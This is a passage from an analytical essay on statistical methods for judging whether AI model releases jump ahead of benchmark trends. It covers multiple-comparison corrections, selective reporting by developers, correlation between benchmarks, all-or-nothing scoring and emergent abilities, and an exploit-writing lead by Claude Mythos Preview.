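and accept the $k$ smallest p-values. A single outstanding result among 20 benchmarks still has to pass at 0.25%. But if four benchmarks stand out, each only has to pass at 1%, which is 4.5 standard errors with five earlier scores. If ten do, the bar drops to 3.2. The method is much kinder to a release that is ahead on many benchmarks than to one that is far ahead on a single benchmark.

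*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, planted known effects in its data and checked which methods found them. Holm's method flagged almost the same cases as Bonferroni's. Benjamini and Hochberg's method found more of the planted effects, but a much larger share of what it flagged was false.

For GPT-4, no metric passes any of the three corrections. HellaSwag, the strongest result, fails the strictest test, and MMLU, the next strongest at 9%, is too weak for HellaSwag to pass under a more lenient correction.

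All three also require you to decide which tests belong together. For a single release, that might be its 20 benchmarks, but if you went looking for the most surprising release of the year, it is every benchmark for every release you looked at. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, gives an example with nine models ranked by MMLU score. A reader would mostly care about the eight gaps between neighbours, but the ranking implies a comparison between every pair of models, so the correction covers all 36 pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps are no longer statistically significant.

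### Comparisons that nobody counts

Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one test can still have a multiple comparisons problem. If the data had come out differently, the researcher might have run a different test that seemed just as reasonable, and the error rate has to account for those other tests.

They imagine a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to do better or worse on a maths test depending on whether the questions are about health care or the military. The effect might show up only among men or only among women, and either result would fit the theory. The researcher runs one analysis and doesn't search the data for a significant result, but several different results could have counted as a success.

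Judging a model release involves at least five choices of this kind.

The size of a jump depends on when the trend data start. Ho and colleagues find that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their combined scale if the data start in 2023, and by 0.42 if they include earlier models. A new model that gains 0.3 units in six months would be about two weeks ahead of the steeper trend and two and a half months ahead of the shallower one. AI Impacts reassesses the best-guess trend at each new data point, which is sensible but makes the trend depend partly on a researcher's reaction to the data.

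Searching for the date when a trend changed also creates false alarms. Ho and colleagues built a detector that looks for the point where progress speeds up and reports an acceleration if the rate of progress has at least doubled. On simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using it to flag cases for further study.

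**Scale.** Switching from percentage points to log-odds doubled the number of benchmarks on which GPT-4 was ahead of trend.

A weak baseline makes any gain look larger. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers on improving models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards. The replicators found that the papers had significantly under-reported how well the models did before training.

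A company can run the same model with different settings, such as the prompt, the number of attempts or the amount of reasoning. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a finding that prompt formatting alone can change a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. That is an extreme case, but a five-point difference would be enough to create or remove a jump on many benchmarks.

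People usually calculate how far ahead of trend a model is when it already seems impressive, and rarely when it seems dull, so the published calculations have a selection bias. AI Impacts' historical cases have the same bias.

With only two options for each of the first four choices, there are 16 ways to analyse one benchmark, or 320 possible analyses across 20 benchmarks. Most of these would give similar answers, so they count as far fewer than 320 independent tests. But someone who picks the most striking of the 16 analyses for each benchmark will find false jumps more than 5% of the time.

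*An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) considers adjusting the threshold, committing to an analysis in advance, reporting how the result changes under other analyses, and giving up on tests with fixed error rates. Committing in advance is unusually easy for model releases because all the data for the prior trend exist before the launch, so anyone could publish the trend line, the scale and the threshold the day before. Reporting several analyses is useful after the launch, as with the seven versions of the GPT-4 count.

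### The scores that developers publish

So far, the person choosing the comparisons has been an analyst. Developers also make choices, and outsiders usually can't see them.

Picking favourable tests can make many methods look like the best one. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on every possible selection from 13 datasets. Papers in that field typically report about four datasets. If the four were chosen to favour a particular method, 46% of the methods could be presented as the best, and 77% as among the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

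In *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), the maintainers of a large collection of datasets for classifying time series invented a deliberately worthless method and reported its results on 20 of their datasets. It beat the baseline on all 20 because they had picked those datasets after seeing the results.

There is some evidence of selection in AI launches. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A table put together that way may not describe any model that people can use, and it would make the release look further ahead of trend than any single model was, even if every score were accurate.

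Developers can also report higher scores than outside researchers get. *GardenBench* (2026) gives the example of a Gemini model for which Google reported 71.8% on MMLU, while outside researchers using the same number of sample questions got 65.22%. That difference equals about five months of progress at the rate before GPT-4, which is more than GPT-4's lead over the MMLU trend.

Missing scores are harder to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. The likely reason is saturation, but developers may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or because the result would be unflattering. If they leave out bad results, the remaining benchmarks will show jumps too often. Many benchmarks also appear in only one launch table, so they have no earlier trend.

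Ho and colleagues tested for this kind of selection and didn't find much. They took 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine on which at least one major developer had published a score and ten on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers had used, which is about two and a half months of progress. When they split the benchmarks at random, differences of that size came up fairly often, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.37.

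This is some evidence that developers don't greatly inflate their scores across the board. But 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out an effect of two or three months, which is as large as many of the leads in question. The test also couldn't detect a company leaving one bad score out of one launch table, because it counted a benchmark as used if any developer had ever reported a score on it.

#### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

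The most detailed study of selective reporting, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses a statistical model to turn the votes into a score for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents. The study covers about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025.

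"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 private versions on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025.

Publishing the best of several noisy scores gives a result that is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

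*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses simulation to estimate the gain from testing more versions of a model, but gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that either number would simply reflect how much variation the researchers had assumed. Its own simulation puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and it says the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

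LMArena also separates real improvement from lucky scores, which the simulation had combined. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, it points out that if a company tries several different models and releases the best one, users do get a better model, so only the part of the gain that comes from a lucky score is an error.

LMArena seems right about the size of the error. The 95% ranges for the two identical copies were about 20 points either way, so each score had a standard error of roughly 10 points. Two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is ordinary. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. That's well below 100 points, but it could still move a model past several competitors.

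When the error occurs matters more for judging jumps than how large it is in the long run. People decide within the first few days of a release whether it was a jump, when it has the fewest new votes. LMArena has since planned to mark a model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes if the model's developer tested more than 10 versions at once.

Private testing also gives companies more data from the site's users. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that this result doesn't carry over to the live site, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge. Still, it shows that training on similar data can produce a large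 gain on one metric. No correction for multiple comparisons would catch such a gain, because it isn't due to luck.

### Are some jumps too large to need a test?

One could reply that a jump of many years needs no significance test. The atomic bomb, for example, was so far above the earlier trend in explosives that no one needs to ask how many other metrics AI Impacts looked at.

Gelman and Loken likewise write that multiple comparisons would not be a huge problem if real differences and samples were large and measurement errors and variation were small. For example, with ten earlier scores, a result 7.1 standard errors above the line would survive a correction for 1,000 comparisons (last column of the table of thresholds), which is more comparisons than most analysts could make by accident.

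But a jump that is large in years isn't always large compared with the scatter. The years-of-progress formula divides by the past rate, so on a benchmark that has barely moved, a small gain can count as many years of progress. One standard error of the prediction equaled about two months of progress on MMLU before GPT-4, and about a year on HellaSwag. A model one year ahead of trend would therefore have been about six standard errors above the prediction on MMLU but only about one on HellaSwag, which is an ordinary result.

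When the past rate is close to zero, the number of years means little. On GSM-8K, for example, a 1.5-point difference in PaLM's earlier score more than tripled GPT-4's lead in years.

So the reply holds when the benchmark has a fairly long and steady history, the excess is many standard errors as well as many years, and the new score is comparable with the old ones. Comparability matters because a changed prompt or leaked test questions can produce a gain of any size.

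Few language model releases meet these conditions, because their leads are usually measured in months and their benchmarks are new. Claude Mythos Preview's ten-month lead on SWE-bench Verified doesn't meet them, because the benchmark's trend had stalled just before the release.

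## Do benchmarks rise together or separately?

The 64% chance of a false jump in 20 benchmarks applies only if the benchmarks are independent. Real benchmarks aren't independent, because a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. If a release is ahead of trend on ten benchmarks that test the same ability, that is closer to one jump than to ten.

Benchmark scores rise together, and a single dimension explains most of the differences between models. But a jump is a deviation from trend, and these deviations probably move together less than the scores do.

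### One main dimension

Researchers usually study whether benchmarks rise together with principal component analysis. It takes a table of models' scores on many benchmarks and finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. With ten benchmarks, the first component would capture little more than a tenth of the variation if they were unrelated, and nearly all of it if they measured the same thing. Factor analysis, a related method, describes only the variation that benchmarks share, leaving out what is specific to each one.

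*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) reduced the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks to three factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that one general factor explained about 66% of the variation in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests.

Newer studies mostly find a stronger first component. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also uses that firm's scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses published scores for major releases from 2019 to 2025. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers only cybersecurity tasks.

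| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | index benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at several settings) | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | 95% |

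The share depends heavily on which tasks and models are in the table. It is high when the tasks are few and similar, or when the models range from very weak to very strong. Epoch AI's lower figure comes from a more varied set of tasks that includes video, games and spatial design. Many scores in that set were also missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from similar models.

The number of further dimensions is less clear. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds one factor that explains almost 70% of the variation and keeps up to three factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracts eight factors from 60 models' scores on 44 benchmarks. Zhu points out that the count depends as much on the statistical rule for keeping a factor as on the data.

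Epoch AI's second component, which is only borderline significant, gives high weights to benchmarks that involve operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights to those that test vision or the hardest maths problems. The five models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

Zhu tested whether extra dimensions help predict scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis. For four benchmarks of work-like tasks, a plain average of the other eleven scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. But the average predicted better than the three factors when Zhu used methods based on decision trees.

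One dimension might dominate for either of two reasons, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so raising it raises every score. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

Scores look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds, but jumps would differ. In the deep world, an unusually good model should be ahead of trend almost everywhere, so a jump on only one benchmark would be a reason to suspect that benchmark. In the contingent world, such a jump may only show where the company spent its money. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as possibly stronger evidence. However, it notes that training on specialised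 data might still improve a model at other tasks.

### Scores and deviations from trend

All of these studies correlate scores. Suppose two benchmarks each rise by 20 points a year for four years, and models scatter around both trends by about five points. Even if the scatter on one is independent of the scatter on the other, the scores will have a correlation of about 0.96, because late models beat early ones on both. But a release that is ahead of trend on one benchmark is no more likely than usual to be ahead on the other.

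Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

Krakauer's paper comes closest to the right calculation. He fitted a straight line over time to each of five benchmarks and correlated the residuals. Removing the trend lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The remaining correlations varied a lot between pairs. The correlation was 0.90 between GSM-8K and HumanEval, and 0.86 between GPQA Diamond and MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 0.47 between GSM-8K and GPQA Diamond.

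Zhu also removed the time trend, which cut the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty range for this 15-point fall runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the data don't establish that removing the trend lowers the share. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the effect of model size instead of date. On 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

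So deviations from trend are still correlated, but these figures are probably too high for judging new releases, because the studies include all kinds of models, not only the ones that set records. Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat, for example, came out four months after GPT-4 and was the weakest of the 19 models in Krakauer's main analysis. Measured against one shared time trend, a model like that is below trend on nearly every benchmark, while a much larger model from the same year is above it on nearly every benchmark. This gap between small and large models raises the correlations, but we can't infer from it whether a frontier release that is ahead on coding will also be ahead on maths.

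Testing whether benchmarks rise together would require measuring how far each record-setting release deviates from earlier frontier scores on every benchmark, then correlating those deviations. No published study appears to have done this. The data are thin because few releases set records on many benchmarks at once. GPT-4 was six years ahead on HellaSwag, four months ahead on MMLU and slightly behind on the other five benchmarks. That doesn't look like a strong correlation, but it is only one release.

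Krakauer also removed the first component to see which benchmarks were still correlated. Seven of the ten pairs became negatively correlated. The average correlation was −0.24, but removing a component that weights five benchmarks almost equally forces it to about −0.25 anyway, so the individual pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond stayed positively correlated at 0.59, and GSM-8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM-8K and GPQA Diamond fell to −0.80. If frontier releases behave the same way, jumps will come in groups. A model with unusually good reasoning would be ahead on both MATH and GPQA Diamond, and those two jumps would mostly reflect the same improvement.

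### How many metrics is a set of benchmarks worth?

Geneticists have had the same problem for a long time. They test many genetic variants for a link to a disease, but people inherit neighbouring variants together, so the tests overlap. Nyholt (2004), in *A simple correction for multiple testing for single-nucleotide polymorphisms in linkage disequilibrium*, proposed a way to estimate how many independent tests a set of overlapping ones is worth. For $M$ metrics, the effective number is:

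$$M_{\text{eff}} = 1 + (M-1)\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}(\lambda)}{M}\right)$$

The $\lambda$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of metrics. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation that one component captures, and they add up to $M$. If the metrics are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1, so their variance is 0 and the formula gives $M$. If the metrics are perfectly correlated, the first eigenvalue is $M$ and the rest are 0, so their variance is $M$ and the formula gives 1.

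You can skip the eigenvalues, because $\text{Var}(\lambda)/M$ equals the average squared correlation between pairs. For 20 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = 1 + 19 \times (1 - 0.8^2) = 7.8$$

So the 20 benchmarks are worth about eight. Krakauer's average of 0.71 would make them worth about ten, and Kearns's 0.48 about sixteen.

The formula is a rule of thumb. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) compares it with three others. The four formulas essentially agree when tests are unrelated or identical, but differ when tests are partly related. For the 20 benchmarks above, the other three give 5, 7.8 and 20. Krakauer uses a different measure, which gives 1.5, but it estimates how many dimensions account for most of the variation, not how many chances there are of a false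 jump.

To calculate the chance of false jumps in a simple case, suppose an on-trend release is scored on 20 benchmarks, its deviations follow a bell curve, and each deviation has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold for a jump.

| Correlation between deviations | Effective number by Nyholt's formula | Chance of 1 or more false jumps | Chance of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 64% | 1.6% |
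| 0.5 | 15 | 34% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 19% | 9% |

At a correlation of 0.8, Nyholt's number of eight independent benchmarks is cautious. Eight independent benchmarks would give a 34% chance of at least one false jump, but the true chance is 19%, about what four would give. Nyholt's number works better in a Bonferroni correction. Dividing the 5% level by eight holds the chance of any false jump to about 4%, while dividing by 20 holds it to under 2% and makes real jumps needlessly hard to detect. On a benchmark with five earlier scores, correcting for eight metrics instead of 20 lowers the threshold from 7.5 standard errors to 5.4.

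The last column matters more for anyone who counts jumps. Correlation makes a single false jump less likely but clusters of them much more likely. At a correlation of 0.8, an ordinary release would show ten or more jumps about 4% of the time, compared with practically never if the benchmarks were independent.

It's debatable whether to call such a cluster false. If a model is ahead on ten overlapping benchmarks, it is probably somewhat better than the trend predicted, perhaps because the company delayed the launch or trained a larger model than usual. But the ten jumps are roughly one piece of evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often earlier releases were that far ahead overall.

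### Why single tasks jump more than averages

Averaging removes the part of each deviation that the tasks don't share. If single-task deviations have a typical size of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $r$, the average of $M$ tasks has a typical deviation of:

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}+\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)r}$$

With 20 unrelated tasks, averaging cuts the deviations by about 78%. At a correlation of 0.71, it cuts them by only 15%.

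Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, fitted curves to models' scores against the computing power used to train them, then predicted the scores of models trained with ten times as much. On average, the predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the combined BIG-Bench Hard score and about 18 points for individual tasks.

This gives an indirect estimate of how correlated deviations from trend are. By the formula above, errors on the average can be a third as large as errors on single tasks only if the correlation between task errors is at most about 0.11, far below Krakauer's 0.71. The estimate is rough because it assumes similar errors on every task and comes from old models and tasks narrower than most benchmarks. But it supports the suspicion that deviations from a trend are much less correlated than scores are, so 20 metrics might be more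 informative than ten.

Some tasks follow the trend much better than others. Kearns fitted the same type of curve to each of his 19 tasks, based on the number of parameters in a model. Model size explained 52% of the variation on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but only 12% on a set of logic puzzles about who is lying. Predictions from one benchmark to another also vary in accuracy. When Ho and colleagues used one benchmark at a time to predict METR's time horizons, the median benchmark explained 62% of the variation, less than their combined scale did. Some benchmarks did better, but they had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so that was probably noise.

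### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tasks give no credit for a nearly correct answer, and this can turn steady improvement into a sudden jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) explain why in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If an answer has $L$ parts, such as the digits of a sum, and the model gets each part right independently with probability $p$, the chance of a fully correct answer is $p^L$.

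Here is a model family that improves by exactly ten points a year on each part of a ten-part answer:

| Year | Each part correct | All ten parts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

In the middle column, the year-5 model is exactly on trend. In the right-hand column, the past rate is about 3.5 points a year and the new gain is 24 points, so the years-of-progress formula puts the same model almost six years ahead. Switching the right-hand column to log-odds removes the jump and puts the model about a month behind trend. This is another reason to prefer log-odds when a benchmark requires many steps to go right, as tasks for AI agents often do. On a 32-step task like the simulated network attack in The Last Ones, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% would raise the rate of complete runs from 3%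 to 52%.

Researchers first argued about this in connection with "emergent abilities", which seem to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks written by many researchers, came with two measures of how performance changes with model size. "Linearity" is high when performance improves smoothly. "Breakthroughness" is high when it improves suddenly, and Schaeffer and colleagues use it to screen for emergent abilities:

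$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{lowest score}}{\sqrt{\text{median of the squared steps between neighbouring sizes}}}$$

The sign is negative if the lowest score comes from a larger model than the highest.

The measure can miss an obvious jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5, below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The result also depends on the number of models. Eleven models that improve in equal steps would get a result of 10, higher than that of the four with the jump.

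The distinction between the two kinds of task still seems real. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed models through training on 12 tasks with high linearity and 6 with high breakthroughness. Accuracy rose gradually on the first group, but on the second it rose steeply once the models' general error at predicting text fell below a certain level.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had claimed on BIG-bench appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match with the right answer and multiple choice. That share would be more telling if we knew how many BIG-bench tasks used those rules. Their experiments are stronger evidence. OpenAI's GPT-3 models seemed to learn four-digit addition suddenly, but the same answers showed steady progress when the researchers counted wrong characters instead. Larger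 test sets showed that even the small models, which had seemed unable to add at all, did better than chance. The sudden gains of Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks also disappeared when the score reflected how much probability the model gave to the right option.

Partial credit doesn't always remove the jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) showed three BIG-bench tasks with sudden gains under every available metric, including several that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' MMLU performance during training and found the same tipping point with accuracy and with two continuous scores. Counting wrong characters can also be too generous, according to the 2025 survey. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, it gets only one character wrong but is off by 7,000.

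Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained 200 copies of a small model at each size to add numbers, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes, some copies learned to add numbers longer than those in the training data and others failed, with few in between. The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As the models got larger, the share of successful copies rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped. A developer who trains one model at each size would see a sudden or smooth gain partly by luck.

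In a similar experiment, Zhao and colleagues took an existing language model with half a billion parameters, reset its upper layer 80 times with different random values, and retrained it each time on news text mixed with some MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, some copies scored near zero and others scored 25% or more, which is at least as good as guessing. The copies near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, a single skill that every question on the benchmark requires.

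If frontier models also learn some skills by luck, a release can be ahead of trend on one benchmark for reasons that are little help in predicting the next model's results. The effect should be largest on benchmarks where every question depends on the same skill, because good and bad luck will partly cancel out when questions need different skills.

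## Is a jump on one metric enough?

A jump on one metric can be enough when that metric matters so much that the others hardly count. A model that could break into any bank would be alarming even if its maths scores were exactly on trend. Otherwise, a single jump seems like weak grounds for judging the whole model, because luck can put a release far ahead on one benchmark.

### One metric that matters

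AI Impacts (2015) counts an event if it caused a large robust discontinuity "in at least one interesting metric". The rule is generous because the group wanted to know whether AI might suddenly change any socially important quantity, such as the share of the world's wealth that one entity owns, and one such change would be enough to worry about. The group was also studying the circumstances in which large discontinuities arise, and for that it needed many examples more than a strict definition.

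The answer depends a lot on which metrics count as "interesting", because every technology has many possible metrics. For cotton gins, which separate cotton fibres from seeds, AI Impacts lists eight, including cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injuries. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was about 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in pounds ginned per person per day, but AI Impacts doubts that it was a large jump on cost.

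AI Impacts leaves out metrics that would show jumps for uninteresting reasons. Some are constructed to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Katja Grace's street around the time her household found the cheapest shop. Others measure something nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. The group also leaves out near copies of a metric already known to contain a jump. For example, if explosive power per gram jumps, so will explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb.

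Benchmarks have similar problems. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that existing models got wrong, so part of the next model's gain came from that selection. GPT-4's one large lead was on HellaSwag, but few people need a program that picks the most likely ending to a short passage. Two benchmarks that both test repairing bugs in open-source code measure nearly the same thing.

AI Impacts also says that its cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities, because it went looking for them. It gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. Even so, only 12 of its 38 metrics had a large robust discontinuity at any point in their history. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

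Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked a feature of a product, meaning something useful that isn't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These 16 had 73 of the 88 discontinuities, or 4.6 each. Six other trends tracked something closer to a product's overall performance, and they averaged only 0.3 discontinuities each, none of them large. Six trends are too few to be conclusive, but the difference suggests that a jump on a narrow skill should count for less than a jump in how well a model does the work people want done.

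### Requiring a number of metrics

A stricter rule is to require jumps on several metrics. Counting the benchmarks that pass a 5% test doesn't work well, because some will pass by chance. In *Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses*, Benjamini and Heller (2008) developed a better method, the partial conjunction test, which checks whether at least $k$ out of $n$ effects are real. *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses* (2021) defines the null hypothesis to be rejected as at most $k-1$ of the effects being real. Geneticists can use the test to check whether a gene's link to a disease holds up in several studies. For a model release, each "effect" would be a benchmark on which the model is truly ahead of trend.

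The test sets aside the $k-1$ strongest results and asks whether the rest still contain evidence of an effect. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, applied it to language software and give two ways to do the calculation. Both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. The Bonferroni version uses only the $k$-th smallest:

$$p^{k/n} = (n-k+1)\,p_{(k)}$$

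The other version, based on a method by the statistician Ronald Fisher, combines that p-value with all the larger ones:

$$p^{k/n} = P\left(\chi^2_{2(n-k+1)} \ge -2\sum_{i=k}^{n}\ln p_{(i)}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the probability that a chi-squared variable is at least as large as the sum calculated from the p-values. To count effects, we calculate this probability for $k=1$, then raise $k$ until it goes above 5%. The last $k$ for which it was 5% or less is a lower limit on the number of real effects, with 95% confidence.

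Suppose a release has these p-values on ten benchmarks: 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.02, 0.04, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Six are below 5%.

| $k$ | $k$-th smallest p-value | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.018 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.032 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

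For $k=4$, the Bonferroni calculation gives 7 × 0.006 = 0.042, which passes. For $k=5$, it gives 6 × 0.02 = 0.12, which fails. So the release is truly ahead on at least four benchmarks by the Bonferroni version and at least five by the Fisher version.

Fisher's version detects more differences because it uses more of the data, but it assumes that the results are independent. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets on which two programs were equally good. Counting p-values below 5% gave at least one false difference in 96.3% of simulations, compared with 2.1% for the Fisher version and 0.1% for the Bonferroni version. They then made 66 of the 100 results correlated, in two groups with correlations of 0.2 and 0.5. The Fisher version's error rate rose to 23.4%, while the Bonferroni version's stayed below 5%. Language model benchmarks are correlated too, so the Bonferroni version is safer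 for them.

In one real example, Dror and colleagues compared Mate and Redshift, two programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, on seven kinds of text, such as news and telephone conversations. Mate was ahead on all seven, by 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points, but only two of the differences were significant at 5% on their own. Dror and colleagues could confirm one difference with the Bonferroni version and five with the Fisher version, which they recommend here because the texts are separate.

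Two hypothetical language model releases are each tested on ten benchmarks. The first, a specialist, is far ahead on one benchmark, with a p-value of 0.0001, and ordinary on the other nine, with p-values spread evenly from 0.15 to 0.95. The second, a generalist, is a little ahead on all ten, with p-values of 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15.

| Release | P-values below 5% | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
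|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| Generalist | 2 | 0 | at least 8 |

Requiring a jump on even two benchmarks rules out a model that jumps on only one, however large the jump. The atomic bomb would fail a similar test, because it showed a clear jump in energy per unit of weight but not in cost-effectiveness.

How to interpret the generalist's result depends on how independent its ten small leads are. If they are independent, an on-trend model would be very unlikely to be slightly ahead on all ten, and the release deserves some credit. If they are almost perfectly correlated, they amount to one small lead with a p-value around 0.08, which is unremarkable. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly frontier releases' deviations from trend are correlated across metrics, so we can't confidently judge this kind of release with the required-count rule.

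### Software flaws after Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent candidate for a specialist. It was close to trend on several benchmarks, but Anthropic described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws.

An attacker needs two separate skills, first to find a flaw in a program and then to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't.

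There is good evidence of a jump in writing exploits. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That estimate comes mostly from exploit-writing benchmarks. Much of the lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, which tests attacks on programs that control cryptocurrency. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month, was three months ahead of trend, with an interval of one to five months.

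These four benchmarks show how easily a required count can change. In the May comparison, Mythos Preview was at least three months ahead on two of six individual benchmarks. Counting each of these four as a jump raises the total to six of ten. But all four test the ability to attack software, so by AI Impacts' standard they might be near copies of each other.

The evidence on finding flaws is less direct because there were no unsaturated public benchmarks for it. Epoch AI (2026) instead counted the high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. These organisations published about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the Mythos Preview announcement. In early July, Luke Emberson, a researcher at Epoch AI, had put June's total at more than 3.5 times the old record. Later changes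 to the database raised that record from about 440 to 490, which lowered the ratio to a little over three.

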